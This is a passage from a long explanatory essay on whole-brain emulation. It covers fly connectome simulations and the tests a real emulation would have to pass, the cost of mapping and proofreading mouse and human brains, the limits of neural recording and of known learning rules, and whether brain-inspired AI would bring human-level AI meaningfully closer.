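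A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for using six legs. Brunton's team concluded that the trained network had done all the learning, and that random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's. This is the idea behind *reservoir computing*, in which a fixed network produces a rich mix of activity and a trained output layer picks out the useful parts.

The experiment doesn't reproduce Eon's demonstration. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join its parts together, but Eon itself describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In both cases, though, the ability to walk comes from outside the brain model, so we can learn very little about that model from the walking.

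The journal *eLife* published three reviews with the preprint. The reviewers agreed that the warning was important but found gaps in the argument. The first pointed out that the team had claimed, without testing it, that random wiring would work equally well. That reviewer asked the team to compare the worm's network with three substitutes: a random network, the worm's own connections shuffled, and some other simple system that changes over time. If all of them walked equally well, the details of the wiring wouldn't matter.

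The other reviewers doubted that the result was as meaningless as the team supposed. Worms crawl by bending their bodies rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. One reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would do worse at tasks such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team would have recognised that the model was useless if they had used a fly's brain and hadn't known from the start. *The digital sphinx* doesn't answer this question, which anyone who builds a more realistic simulated fly will need to answer.

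### The male fly connectome

On 3 September 2026 Google announced that its researchers, working with the Janelia Research Campus and others, had mapped the brain and nerve cord of an adult male fly. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues described an earlier release in 2025. About 33,000 of the neurons are in the nerve cord, which the FlyWire map did not include. Researchers can now follow a signal from the brain through the nerve cord to the motor neurons, whereas Eon had to use trained controllers in place of that pathway.

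Within days, programmers were showing the male fly's brain playing the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most didn't show a complete path from the senses to movement. In one, the fly played *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. The demonstration's creator said it had been overtrained on one song and didn't work on others because it made little use of what the fly saw. Other programmers had added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections until it could play. Mineault says the connectome is "beside the point" in those cases. He thinks getting a full loop to work with the wiring intact is still a research problem.

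Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, tested how many of the neurons in a fly simulation a given behaviour needs. They began with Pugliese and colleagues' walking simulator, cut down to 148 neurons. Their search for a smaller circuit had to keep all but three of these, because they either received the stimulus or drove the muscles. The other three lay in between. The small circuit passed all 32 trials with new parameter values, but it failed if any one of the three was missing. In a much larger simulation based on the male fly's whole nervous system, the compulsory neurons couldn't do the task until the search added 93 others, and the standard for passing was much looser.

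These results describe simulators, and Mahdavi and colleagues don't claim that a living fly could walk with so few neurons. But they give another reason not to read much into a virtual fly that walks. If three neurons between input and output are enough to keep a simulated walk going, the walk is almost no evidence that the other neurons in the model are right. The small circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm of walking but no longer changes its pace with the strength of the stimulus, a fault that a short video would be unlikely to reveal.

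### What would count as success?

A test of a brain emulation is convincing only if a trained body or a clever output layer couldn't pass it without an accurate emulation. The comparisons the sphinx's reviewer wanted would help in testing any model. If a simulated fly with shuffled wiring does as well as one with the real wiring, the test isn't measuring how good the emulation is.

The model should predict recordings of neural activity that its builders didn't use to tune it. Lappalainen's visual model has passed such a test for one part of the brain, but nobody can yet run one on a whole fly. Air-filled tubes in the fly's brain scatter and distort light, and many of its cells are only a few micrometres across, so individual cells are hard to record. One method has recorded single cells in roughly the top third of the brain, while methods that cover nearly all of it can't reliably distinguish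 individual cells. Recording is harder still in flies that are free to move.

Good predictions alone wouldn't show that a brain had been emulated either, because a model might match the brain's activity well without emulating anything. The team that recorded most of a larval zebrafish's brain has released the data as a benchmark called ZAPBench, which covers nine kinds of visual scene and keeps one entirely out of the training data. So far, a model given no information about the fish's wiring has managed some short-range predictions by learning only from videos of its brain.

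**Perturbation.** If experimenters silence a neuron in a living fly, silencing its counterpart in the emulation should have the same effect. This is a better test of causes. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would be hopeless, since 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only around 2 million of those pairs share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues have proposed using the wiring map to narrow the measurements to these connected pairs, though this could miss signals that travel outside synapses. Modellers could already test a virtual worm against existing measurements of signals between pairs of neurons, but models without neuropeptides would probably get many wrong.

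**Unscripted behaviour.** The virtual fly should control its own legs through a model of the nerve cord, without a ready-made walking controller. It should also cope with situations its builders didn't plan for, such as dust on its antennae just as it reaches food. Its behaviour should depend on its condition, since hungry flies often prefer cooler places than well-fed ones, and flies kept alone become more aggressive. The Carboncopies Foundation would also look inside the virtual brain, for instance to see whether the internal compass works as it does in a living fly without anyone having programmed it to.

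A fly emulation should be able to learn what a fly can learn, and it should remember what the scanned fly had learned. Today's whole-brain fly models aren't equipped to do either, because their synapses are fixed, with strengths estimated mostly from synapse counts. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to train an animal before scanning it could become a blind test. Researchers would let females repeatedly reject one male fly, leave another male alone, and then scan both. An observer who didn't know which was which would watch the two emulations court a virtual female. Rejected males remember the experience, so the observer should be able to tell which fly had been rejected.

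## How far off are a mouse brain and a human brain?

Today's fly models can't pass most of those tests, but they start from a complete wiring map, which nobody has for a mammal. Researchers have imaged about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and less than a millionth of a human's, in enough detail to see the synapses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the research behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the mouse's brain at 10,000 times the volume of a fly's and the human brain at 30 million times. It names a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle to emulation. For mammals, that means data on the brain's wiring, its activity, and how its synapses change with experience.

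### Mapping the wiring

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers need images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. Some laboratories cut a block of tissue into slices and image them one by one. Others image the exposed face of the block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and image the new face. Both methods are slow. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once, but pauses for maintenance and sample changes reduce their average speed to 100 to 200 million voxels per second. A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres per voxel. Even at the higher speed, one microscope would need about 80 years to image it, and twenty would need four.

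Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, and even a tiny error rate leaves mistakes in most long axons. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices that are 20 nanometres thick. If the software made only one mistake in every 10,000 slices, it would make about five per millimetre, and fewer than 1% of such axons would be traced without one. Some mistakes split one neuron into several pieces, and others merge two neurons into one. Proofreaders check the images and correct both kinds. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly's neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse's, which is much bigger and has more branches.

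The largest dense map of any part of a mouse's brain is the MICrONS consortium's cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Before slicing it, the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons there, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes spread over six days. The images take up more than a petabyte, and software has picked out about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in them. Proofreading has been much slower, and by January 2025, almost nine years after the project began, people had corrected just over 1,700 axons, or one for every 70 neurons in the block. Correcting these axons confirmed more than 500,000 connections. The map is already useful for studying how cortex is wired, but it isn't yet a complete circuit that a modeller could run.

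In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started the BRAIN CONNECTS programme, with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In one project, a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of the loop that joins the cortex to deeper parts of the brain. A $33 million project led by Harvard, with Google among its partners, set out to map an equal volume of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. That project seems to have suffered when the NIH changed its funding priorities in early 2025, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support.

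Ten cubic millimetres is 2 to 3% of a mouse's brain. The Allen Institute's team plans to use two 91-beam microscopes for its five-year project. It would need 40 to 50 of them to image the whole brain in the same time.

### The price of proofreading

The best-known estimate for a complete map of a mouse brain comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. According to Schons's summary of the report, twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, cost $200 million to $300 million, and fill about 500 petabytes of storage. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95% of the total, and the project could take up to 17 years.

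The Wellcome range for proofreading works out at $100 to $300 per neuron for 70 million neurons. Schons puts the current price for rodents higher, at about $1,000 per neuron, which would pay for 40 hours of work at $25 an hour. The table applies his figure to whole brains and compares it with what a $1 billion project could afford.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
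| Proofreading at $1,000 per neuron | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| Budget per neuron in a $1 billion project | about $14 | about 1.2 cents |
| Cut in cost needed to meet that budget | 70-fold | 86,000-fold |
| Proofreading if it became 80 times cheaper | $875 million | about $1.1 trillion |

The budget in the third row must also cover slicing and imaging, so Schons rounds it down to $10 for the mouse and one cent for the human.

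An average of $1,000 per neuron is probably too high. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small cells with few branches, which may be one reason the Wellcome estimate is lower. Humans have a similar share of their neurons there, 69 billion out of 86 billion. But even at $100 per neuron, proofreading a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. A large saving would be enough to make the mouse project affordable, but a human map would require automating proofreading almost entirely.

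### Three ways to make maps cheaper

Schons used to find brain emulation absurd, partly because of the Wellcome figures. He now thinks better tracing software, protein barcodes and expansion microscopy could produce a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million. Later in the essay, he puts the cost of the first map in the "low hundreds of millions". Either figure allows only a few dollars per neuron, so proofreading would have to become almost automatic.

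The tracing software is Google's PATHFINDER. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, describes a test of it on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. The program first divides the images into fragments of neurons and looks for possible ways to join them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then scores each proposed shape, and the program rejects joins that would produce an implausible neuron. Schons says this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, to one hour for every 67,200 cubic micrometres. In 2019, Motta and colleagues needed about 4,000 hours of work to map a block of mouse cortex measuring 90 by 90 by 60 micrometres. At PATHFINDER's rate, the same block would take about seven hours, though the two teams may not have corrected their maps to the same standard.

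An 80-fold saving would bring a mouse brain just within a $1 billion budget, as the last row of the table shows. But the evidence for that saving comes from a small piece of cortex, and many axons in a whole brain run much further, which creates more chances for error. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the newest tools make it affordable to reconstruct a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain completely, but a mouse's brain is more than 400 times that size.

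Other tools have shown smaller savings. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, used past corrections to train a program that chooses which errors are worth a proofreader's time. On the male fly's nervous system, they estimated that it would give 90% of the benefit of one stage of proofreading at a fifth of the cost. The program also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which would have taken a person four years. But this raised the share of the fly's connections in the map by only 1.3 percentage points, perhaps because each leftover fragment carries few synapses. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time. One can't multiply such savings together, because different programs may catch the same easy mistakes and leave the same hard ones. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) still described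 proofreading after automated tracing as necessary for any large map to be free of splits and merges.

E11 Bio's protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to deliver the genes for 18 proteins, so that each neuron produces its own combination. They then stain the tissue for one set of proteins after another and read each cell's combination under a light microscope. If a slice is damaged or an axon is too thin to follow, software can look for the same barcode on the far side of the gap, even hundreds of micrometres away. With 18 proteins that are either present or absent, there are at most 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, barcodes. In a brain of 70 million neurons, each barcode would occur hundreds of times on average, so the software would still need a neuron's position and shape to tell it from others with the same barcode.

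In E11 Bio's demonstration, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with single-colour labels. The demonstration covered about 10 million cubic micrometres of hippocampus, around one fifty-thousandth of a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the method unproven at scale. It also requires giving the viruses to a living animal, which must then make the proteins for long enough to fill its neurons. This would be much harder to arrange in a person.

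Expansion microscopy addresses both the cost of imaging and the lack of chemical information. Ordinary light microscopes blur together details less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers therefore embed the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, anchor the tissue's molecules to the gel, and add water to make it swell. If the gel swells evenly to 16 times its original width, details 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can separate them. Fluorescent labels can also show which proteins are at each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly can't.

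A method called LICONN has produced a dense reconstruction of mouse cortex in this way, with accuracy comparable to electron microscopy. It imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse's brain, and a hundred would take just under four. The microscopes are of a standard type, so using a hundred is conceivable, but the team would also have to prepare half a million pieces of that size without distorting them or losing track of axons at the edges. Another system, ExA-SPIM, can image a whole expanded mouse brain in 24 hours for each colour of label, but its resolution is more than ten times too coarse to follow every axon. Researchers have shown the necessary speed and resolution separately, but haven't yet combined them on a whole brain.

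Mapping human brain tissue is much further behind. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, but the first release contained only 104 proofread cells, each of which had taken an expert more than 3.5 hours. That is less than the 40 hours for a mouse neuron, probably because the slab was only 170 micrometres thick and most long branches extended beyond it. At present speeds, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human map, again assuming that proofreading is basically automatic.

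### Recording the activity

The widest recording of a mouse's cortex covered about a million neurons, but at only two images per second. Neurons in rodent cortex fire about four times a second on average, and some mouse neurons reach 50 times a second or more, so such a recording can show which neurons were active but usually not the order in which they fired. The protein that makes active neurons glow also blurs the timing, since one common version takes about 150 milliseconds to lose half its brightness.

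Schons estimates that researchers would need to sample each neuron 200 times a second to capture the activity properly. For the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, that is 14 billion measurements per second, about 7,000 times as many as imaging a million neurons twice a second provides. A human brain would require 17 trillion measurements per second.

A faster laser wouldn't close the gap, because these microscopes scan a laser from point to point, so adding neurons leaves less time and light for each one and makes the signal noisier. More laser power would heat and damage the tissue, and the light would still reach only the top millimetre or so of the brain. Voltage imaging, which shows single spikes directly, has recorded just over 300 neurons in mouse cortex for about 20 minutes.

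Electrodes can reach deeper and time each spike to the millisecond, but each probe records only the neurons close to it, and filling a brain with probes would badly damage it. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, used 547 probe insertions in 115 mice to survey what 267 brain areas do during one task. Each mouse contributed only a small part of the data. Ultrasound passes through brain tissue more easily than light does, but so far it can resolve only about a tenth of a millimetre, several times the width of a neuron's cell body. "Neural dust", tiny implants that ultrasound would power and read out, has worked only in rodents' muscles and peripheral nerves. Zanichelli and colleagues believe no foreseeable technology will record a whole mouse brain, with neural dust as the one speculative exception.

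Recording single neurons optically in people would require genetic engineering as well as surgery. Researchers can instead record with electrodes during operations that patients need anyway. In one study of eight patients, they recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

### Inferring function from structure

For most of a mammal's neurons, modellers would therefore have to infer activity from structure, using a relation they hope to learn from small animals and from pieces of mouse cortex such as the MICrONS block. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest starting with the receptors at individual synapses. Researchers would record from pairs of connected neurons, expand the same tissue after death, and find the smallest set of molecular labels that predicts each synapse's strength. Expansion microscopy might map a handful of labels across a whole brain, but if hundreds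 were needed, each map would require many more rounds of staining and imaging.

Nobody has shown that this works across a mammal's brain, and Schons calls it speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The nearest existing models cover small regions and still rely on recordings. In May 2026 the Allen Institute cited a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of mouse visual cortex to show how far work on mice had got. Billeh and colleagues had published a model of this size in 2020. Only about 52,000 of its neurons are detailed, and the rest are simple units placed around them to prevent artificial edge effects. The team estimated the cell types and connections from many experiments, then adjusted the connections layer by layer until the neurons fired as they do in real mice.

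The model later made predictions about the wiring of visual cortex, and independent experiments confirmed some of them, which suggests that it had captured something real about the circuit. But in 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues found that its pattern of electrical currents across the layers didn't match recordings. They improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. They could do this because visual cortex is one of the best-recorded parts of the mouse brain. In most other parts, modellers would have far fewer recordings with which to find such a mistake.

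The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began before large wiring maps existed, shows how far one can get by filling gaps with rules. Its most significant recent model represents part of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team built it in four main steps:

1. They placed cell bodies of 60 types at the densities found in real tissue.
2. They gave each cell a branching shape, often cloned from a real neuron, and adjusted its ion channels until it fired like cells recorded in the laboratory.
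3. They put synapses where axons and dendrites came close together, then removed many of them to match the densities that others had measured.
4. They added background input to stand in for the missing rest of the brain, and compared the model's activity with recordings.

The model's spontaneous activity was comparable to that of living cortex. When the team simulated the movement of a whisker, the model's responses matched recordings on a millisecond timescale. The team also reproduced experiments in which others had silenced particular neurons with light. This was a considerable achievement for a model that was not wired from a real brain, and later modellers learned much from its methods.

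It did not emulate a rat's brain or any particular piece of one. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense. If real neurons connect by subtler rules than closeness, the model's circuits will be wrong even where the number of synapses is right. The team also had to use data from mice, adult rats and other areas of cortex, and it tested the model partly on whisker responses, although the region being modelled doesn't specialise in whiskers. A match with recordings can't show that the model is right, because many different settings may produce similar activity. MICrONS and its successors can at least replace the third step with real connections.

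### The rules of learning

Even a perfect copy of a mouse's wiring and activity would capture only one moment. If the model's synapses stayed fixed, it could use what the mouse had already learned, but it could hold new information only while some group of neurons kept firing. It could find its way round a familiar maze but could never learn a new one. A human emulation with the same defect might talk sensibly for a minute and then forget the conversation, which would make it a poor candidate for human-level AI.

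For the model to learn, programmers need rules for how each synapse changes. Some changes last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, and existing models handle these fairly well. Others strengthen or weaken a synapse over minutes or hours, or create and remove synapses over days and weeks. One well-known rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the sending neuron fires just after. Researchers derived such rules by stimulating cells in fixed patterns, and nobody knows how well the rules hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs also affect memory, and the simple rules omit these effects.

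Wiring maps can't supply the missing rules, because making one destroys the brain. The map shows how strong or large a synapse was at death, but not what it was like an hour earlier or what activity changed it. Comparing a trained mouse with an untrained one would be of limited help, because their brains would have differed before the training began. Researchers could average over many mice, but each would need its own expensive map, and nobody has yet measured how much the wiring of mice normally varies. Live imaging avoids killing the animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still largely can't track structural changes in synapses reliably.

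The rules might come instead from a huge number of small experiments outside the brain. Each would record a neuron's type, its starting state, the pattern of input it received, and its new state after a certain time. Technicians would grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them with light or electricity, fix them chemically at the chosen moment, and read their molecules under a microscope. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100. The following are very rough estimates for a year's programme, including equipment.

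| Number of measurements | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion |

The main unknown is how many measurements are needed. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of its neighbours, but even 100 million might be too few if the rules depend heavily on context. Neurons in a dish also lack a body, sleep and the natural activity of a living brain, so the rules they follow might not apply in a living brain. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse and watch every step of a change. But each simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million even if programmers rewrote the software for graphics chips, and 10 to 100 times more with the current versions. Most of these rules are probably the same in every member of a species,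 so a successful programme wouldn't have to start again for each new brain.

### Which obstacles would money remove?

Imaging a mouse's brain is the easiest problem to solve with money. The microscopes exist, and the Wellcome estimate for running them is a few hundred million dollars. The data are also manageable. At 10 nanometres per voxel, they would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and one compression program can shrink such images as much as 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing of neurons.

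Proofreading a map of a mouse brain needs better methods, but probably not radically new ones. Software has improved quickly, and if PATHFINDER achieved the same saving across a whole brain, a large but ordinary science budget would cover the work. A human map needs both new methods and far more money. Imaging alone would require factories full of microscopes, and proofreading could cost at most about a cent per neuron in a $1 billion project, or a dollar in a $100 billion one.

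Recording every neuron comes next, because physics limits how far light can travel through the brain and how many electrodes it can hold. No existing method could record them all, even with more equipment. Modellers could do without complete recordings if they learned to infer function from structure. Money can pay for experiments on how to do this, but it can't guarantee that the maps record enough detail for it to work. Schons thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data a mammalian project would need, while *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists feasibility studies among projects of $100 million or more.

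Plasticity is the hardest problem, at least for a system that has to learn. Researchers don't know which molecules matter, how many measurements they would need, or whether results from a dish would apply to a living brain. Testing a model of plasticity would also be slow, because an error too small to notice in the first minute could badly distort the emulation after a month. For the mouse, researchers will probably map the wiring before they fill these gaps in knowledge. Schons hopes for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, but allows for long delays. Researchers could still have a complete map of a mouse's brain for years without being able to emulate the mouse, as has happened with the worm.

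## Could animal brains yield human-level AI without a human emulation?

Once researchers had emulated a mouse brain, they might enlarge the emulation instead of moving on to a human one, keeping the general plan of the mouse's cortex but giving it about a thousand times as many neurons. Or they might work out how parts of animal brains do useful things and write the same methods into an ordinary program. Such programs are called *brain-inspired AI*, and building one wouldn't require a complete emulation of any brain.

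### Enlarging a mouse's brain

The thousandfold figure excludes the cerebellum. Outside it, a mouse has about 18 million neurons and a person about 17 billion. Nearly all of the human ones are in the cortex, the folded outer sheet on which language and planning largely depend.

The argument for enlarging an animal's cortex is that this sheet of neurons looks much the same across mammals. Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, calls it "uniform-ish" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI). In a discussion below the essay, he says that a cortical column, a small bundle of neurons running through the depth of the sheet, probably does a similar calculation in a rat and a person. People would then differ from rats mainly in how many columns they have and how the regions connect. The other large parts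 of the human brain also exist in other mammals, and there was little time for new ones to evolve after our ancestors split from the other apes. Similarly, in machine learning, the language model GPT-3 could do things that its smaller predecessor GPT-2, with much the same design, could not.

Comparisons between species only partly support the idea that enough cortical neurons would produce human-level intelligence. An elephant has more neurons than a person, but only about 5.6 billion of them are in its cortex, a third of the human number, so it isn't strong evidence against the idea. The long-finned pilot whale is stronger evidence. It may have 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice as many as a person, yet it has no technology or anything we recognise as a full language. This may be because it matures faster than a person and lives in open water, with little to pick up or build with. If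 so, the number of neurons isn't enough, and an enlarged mouse brain would also need the right upbringing.

Brain size also scales differently in rodents and primates. Larger rodent species tend to have larger neurons, whereas larger primate species have more neurons of about the same size. A program doesn't have to fit into a skull, so modellers could ignore the rodent pattern, but they would then be building something closer to a primate brain and couldn't get the plan for it from a mouse.

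The wiring shows the difficulty more exactly. If a network has N neurons with s synapses each, the chance that any two are connected is roughly s/N. If the network becomes k times larger and that chance stays the same, each neuron needs ks synapses and the whole network needs k² times as many as before. The MICrONS map of mouse cortex has about 4,400 synapses per neuron, so with k = 1,000 each neuron would need 4.4 million. Human neurons have only a few thousand on average, so s is roughly the same in both species and the chance that two neurons connect is about a thousand times lower in humans. Anyone enlarging a mouse brain would therefore have to decide which connections to keep, and in particular which distant regions to connect, and even a perfect mouse emulation would not provide that information.

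To scale a mouse emulation up to human size, researchers would have to extract the general pattern of the cortex, build a larger network in something like a newborn's state, and let it learn. Copying the adult mouse's wiring a thousand times would not be enough, because much of that wiring records what one mouse has learned, and every copy would contain the same memories. That learning requires the rules of plasticity, which are still missing, so a mouse emulation with fixed synapses might be a great scientific success and still be useless for scaling up.

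The network would also need time to learn. If it needed 18 years of experience, as people do, a model running at ten times the speed of a living brain would take almost two years to train, and the first few attempts would probably fail. It would need a real or virtual body, or at least rich visual and auditory input. It would also need some guidance about what to learn, which older structures beneath the cortex provide in animals. Byrnes gives the example of a signal that marks human speech as worth attending to. A mouse's signals are suited to a mouse's life, so a huge cortex guided by them might become very good at finding food and avoiding predators. Programmers could substitute their own signals. Byrnes doubts that human-level AI needs our social instincts, but he thinks understanding them would help make such a system share human values.

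Another objection is that human intelligence depends on culture. A person raised alone would not invent algebra, and capable people learned most of what they know through language. This objection is weaker than it used to be, because language models can learn to write well from enough text without any specifically human language circuits. Modellers could likewise train an enlarged mouse cortex on books, though nobody knows whether a mouse's learning rules would let it learn as well.

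Enlarging an emulated animal brain is therefore less of a shortcut than it sounds. Researchers who knew the learning rules, the plan of connections between regions and the right guiding signals would already understand much about how the cortex works. They could probably write a program that used those principles directly, without simulating ion channels.

### Learning from partly understood brains

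Byrnes argues that people overestimate how hard this would be because "understanding the brain" has two meanings. One is explaining how every component produces its effects, which he thinks may be practically hopeless even for small systems. He cites a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of only 37 logic gates. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the chip, so it ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Neurons also evolved, and may rely on similar quirks. Neuroscientists have studied one cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters for decades and have its wiring diagram, but they still can't fully explain how it works.

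But those thirty neurons simply produce a rhythm, which a programmer could do in a single line of code. Byrnes generalises that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. He is most confident about the cortex, which he thinks learns patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which house many instincts, because an instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499 others, with no simple explanation of what it is for.

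He concludes, though he admits it sounds odd, that the main principles of human intelligence should be easier to understand than those of a 100-neuron worm. We know which human abilities we want to reproduce, whereas any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations. If he is right, working up from simpler brains is the wrong order for anyone who mainly wants AI. Insects have no cortex, so a fly emulation would test modelling methods without revealing much about the part of the brain he considers most worth copying.

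The rhythm is a convenient example, though, because we already knew how to write one. We also know roughly what the cortex is for, but that doesn't tell us how to write it. Byrnes concedes that the cortex uses some techniques we don't yet understand, and those may be the ones AI lacks. His argument shows that researchers needn't explain every neuron, but it gives less reason to think they can find the missing techniques soon. He calls his own guess of a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

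Some opponents of emulation research take a similar view. They argue that a human emulation has to get nearly every part of the brain right, whereas an AI developer can use just the few parts that are useful. In their view, accurate models of single neurons, pieces of cortex and learning rules will exist long before anyone emulates a person, and AI companies will have the skill and money to exploit them. Modellers will also use machine learning to fill gaps in their data. Training a model to be useful is easier than making it faithful to a human brain, so each gap filled this way will move the project closer to AI. These opponents fear that human-level AI would be dangerous, so they consider partial success worse than failure.

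A project might avoid this by leaving the learning rules out, but a human emulation that couldn't form lasting memories would be no more useful than a language model. Wiring maps may be an exception, because a map can be informative without revealing how synapses learn. The argument describes what would happen if emulation research came close to succeeding, so the scarcity of borrowed ideas so far doesn't refute it.

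At least one company is deliberately trying to use features of the brain in AI. Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. That is more than three times what the NIH set aside for all 11 BRAIN CONNECTS projects. Flourish plans a neuroscience laboratory with its own electron microscopes to study cortical columns, among other things, and wants to build AI models that learn continuously and use far less power. Flourish says a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. The funding shows that some investors find the idea plausible, but it isn't evidence that cortical columns use a method that would work in AI.

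Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation argues more modestly, in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024), that people who want to hedge against AI stalling short of human level should start work on brain emulation now. He relies on Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that the effective computing behind AI would grow more than ten-billion-fold during the 2020s and then slow sharply. By then a single computing cluster might cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chip designers would have used up most of the gains from specialising their chips for AI. If AI has not reached human level at that point, Koene expects further progress to depend on new ideas, some of which may have to come from the brain. This stall had not happened by late 2026, when AI was still improving quickly.

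Koene wants to model whole brains because he thinks how different regions combine their methods matters more than any one method. He also wants the models to reproduce actual circuits from scanned tissue, so that researchers can follow a single thought from start to finish and test their theories against its causes. Byrnes would rather start from what useful algorithms look like and then look for signs of them in the brain. They disagree, in effect, about whether someone could recognise the brain's methods without first building a detailed copy. Koene's approach is slower but gives researchers a clearer way to find out that a theory is wrong.

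### What has neuroscience given AI so far?

The history of AI so far supports the sceptics. The idea of an artificial neural network came from biology, and the idea of convolutional networks came partly from it too. Convolutional networks scan an image for the same feature in every position, loosely like cells in the visual cortex, but they use one set of connection strengths for all positions, which real neurons can't do. Most later advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, came from engineering and mathematics.

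Sometimes ideas went from AI to neuroscience instead. Temporal-difference learning, a method in which a program learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward, grew out of animal psychology and mathematics in the 1980s. In 1997, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons behave as if they signal such a gap, so an algorithm that AI researchers already had helped them understand the brain.

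One reply is that AI researchers rarely looked at simpler brains. James Marshall, who has studied bee brains, thinks AI would have advanced faster if researchers had paid more attention to animals with simpler brains than ours (Fortune, 2022). Bees can navigate and avoid collisions, which engineers would like robots and drones to do. His claim is hard to test because it concerns research that wasn't done. Another reply is that neuroscience has had few accurate models of learning to offer, so its past contribution may be a poor guide to what a good emulation programme would contribute.

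A rough calculation from 2026 tries to put a number on that contribution. Suppose human-level AI is T years away, neuroscience supplies a fraction f of the progress towards it, and the world spends S a year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. An emulation project that spends M then accounts for M/(ST) of the neuroscience, and brings human-level AI forward by

fT × M/(ST) = fM/S years.

The T cancels, so the answer doesn't depend on how far off human-level AI is. For a project of $100 million, the calculation uses these values:

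| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (f) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Project's share of a year's relevant neuroscience (M/S) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time saved | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

So $100 million would speed up AI by about a day. The value of f is mostly a matter of judgment. Neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit for AI's breakthroughs over the field's history, but perhaps 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Neuroscience spending is also only about 2% of what companies spend on AI research and development. That comparison assumes companies would spend more on neuroscience if it were worthwhile, but they may be too impatient for basic research.

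The formula also treats every dollar as equally productive. A project aimed directly at the brain's learning rules might be ten times as productive as the average, but that would still save only about eight days. However, a small average saving can reflect a small chance of a large one. A 1 in 2,300 chance of saving five years also averages 0.8 days. If Flourish spent all of its $500 million on relevant neuroscience, the formula's central values imply that it would save about four days, and its investors are presumably counting on a small chance of saving far more.

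### Do AI systems match animals that use as much computing?

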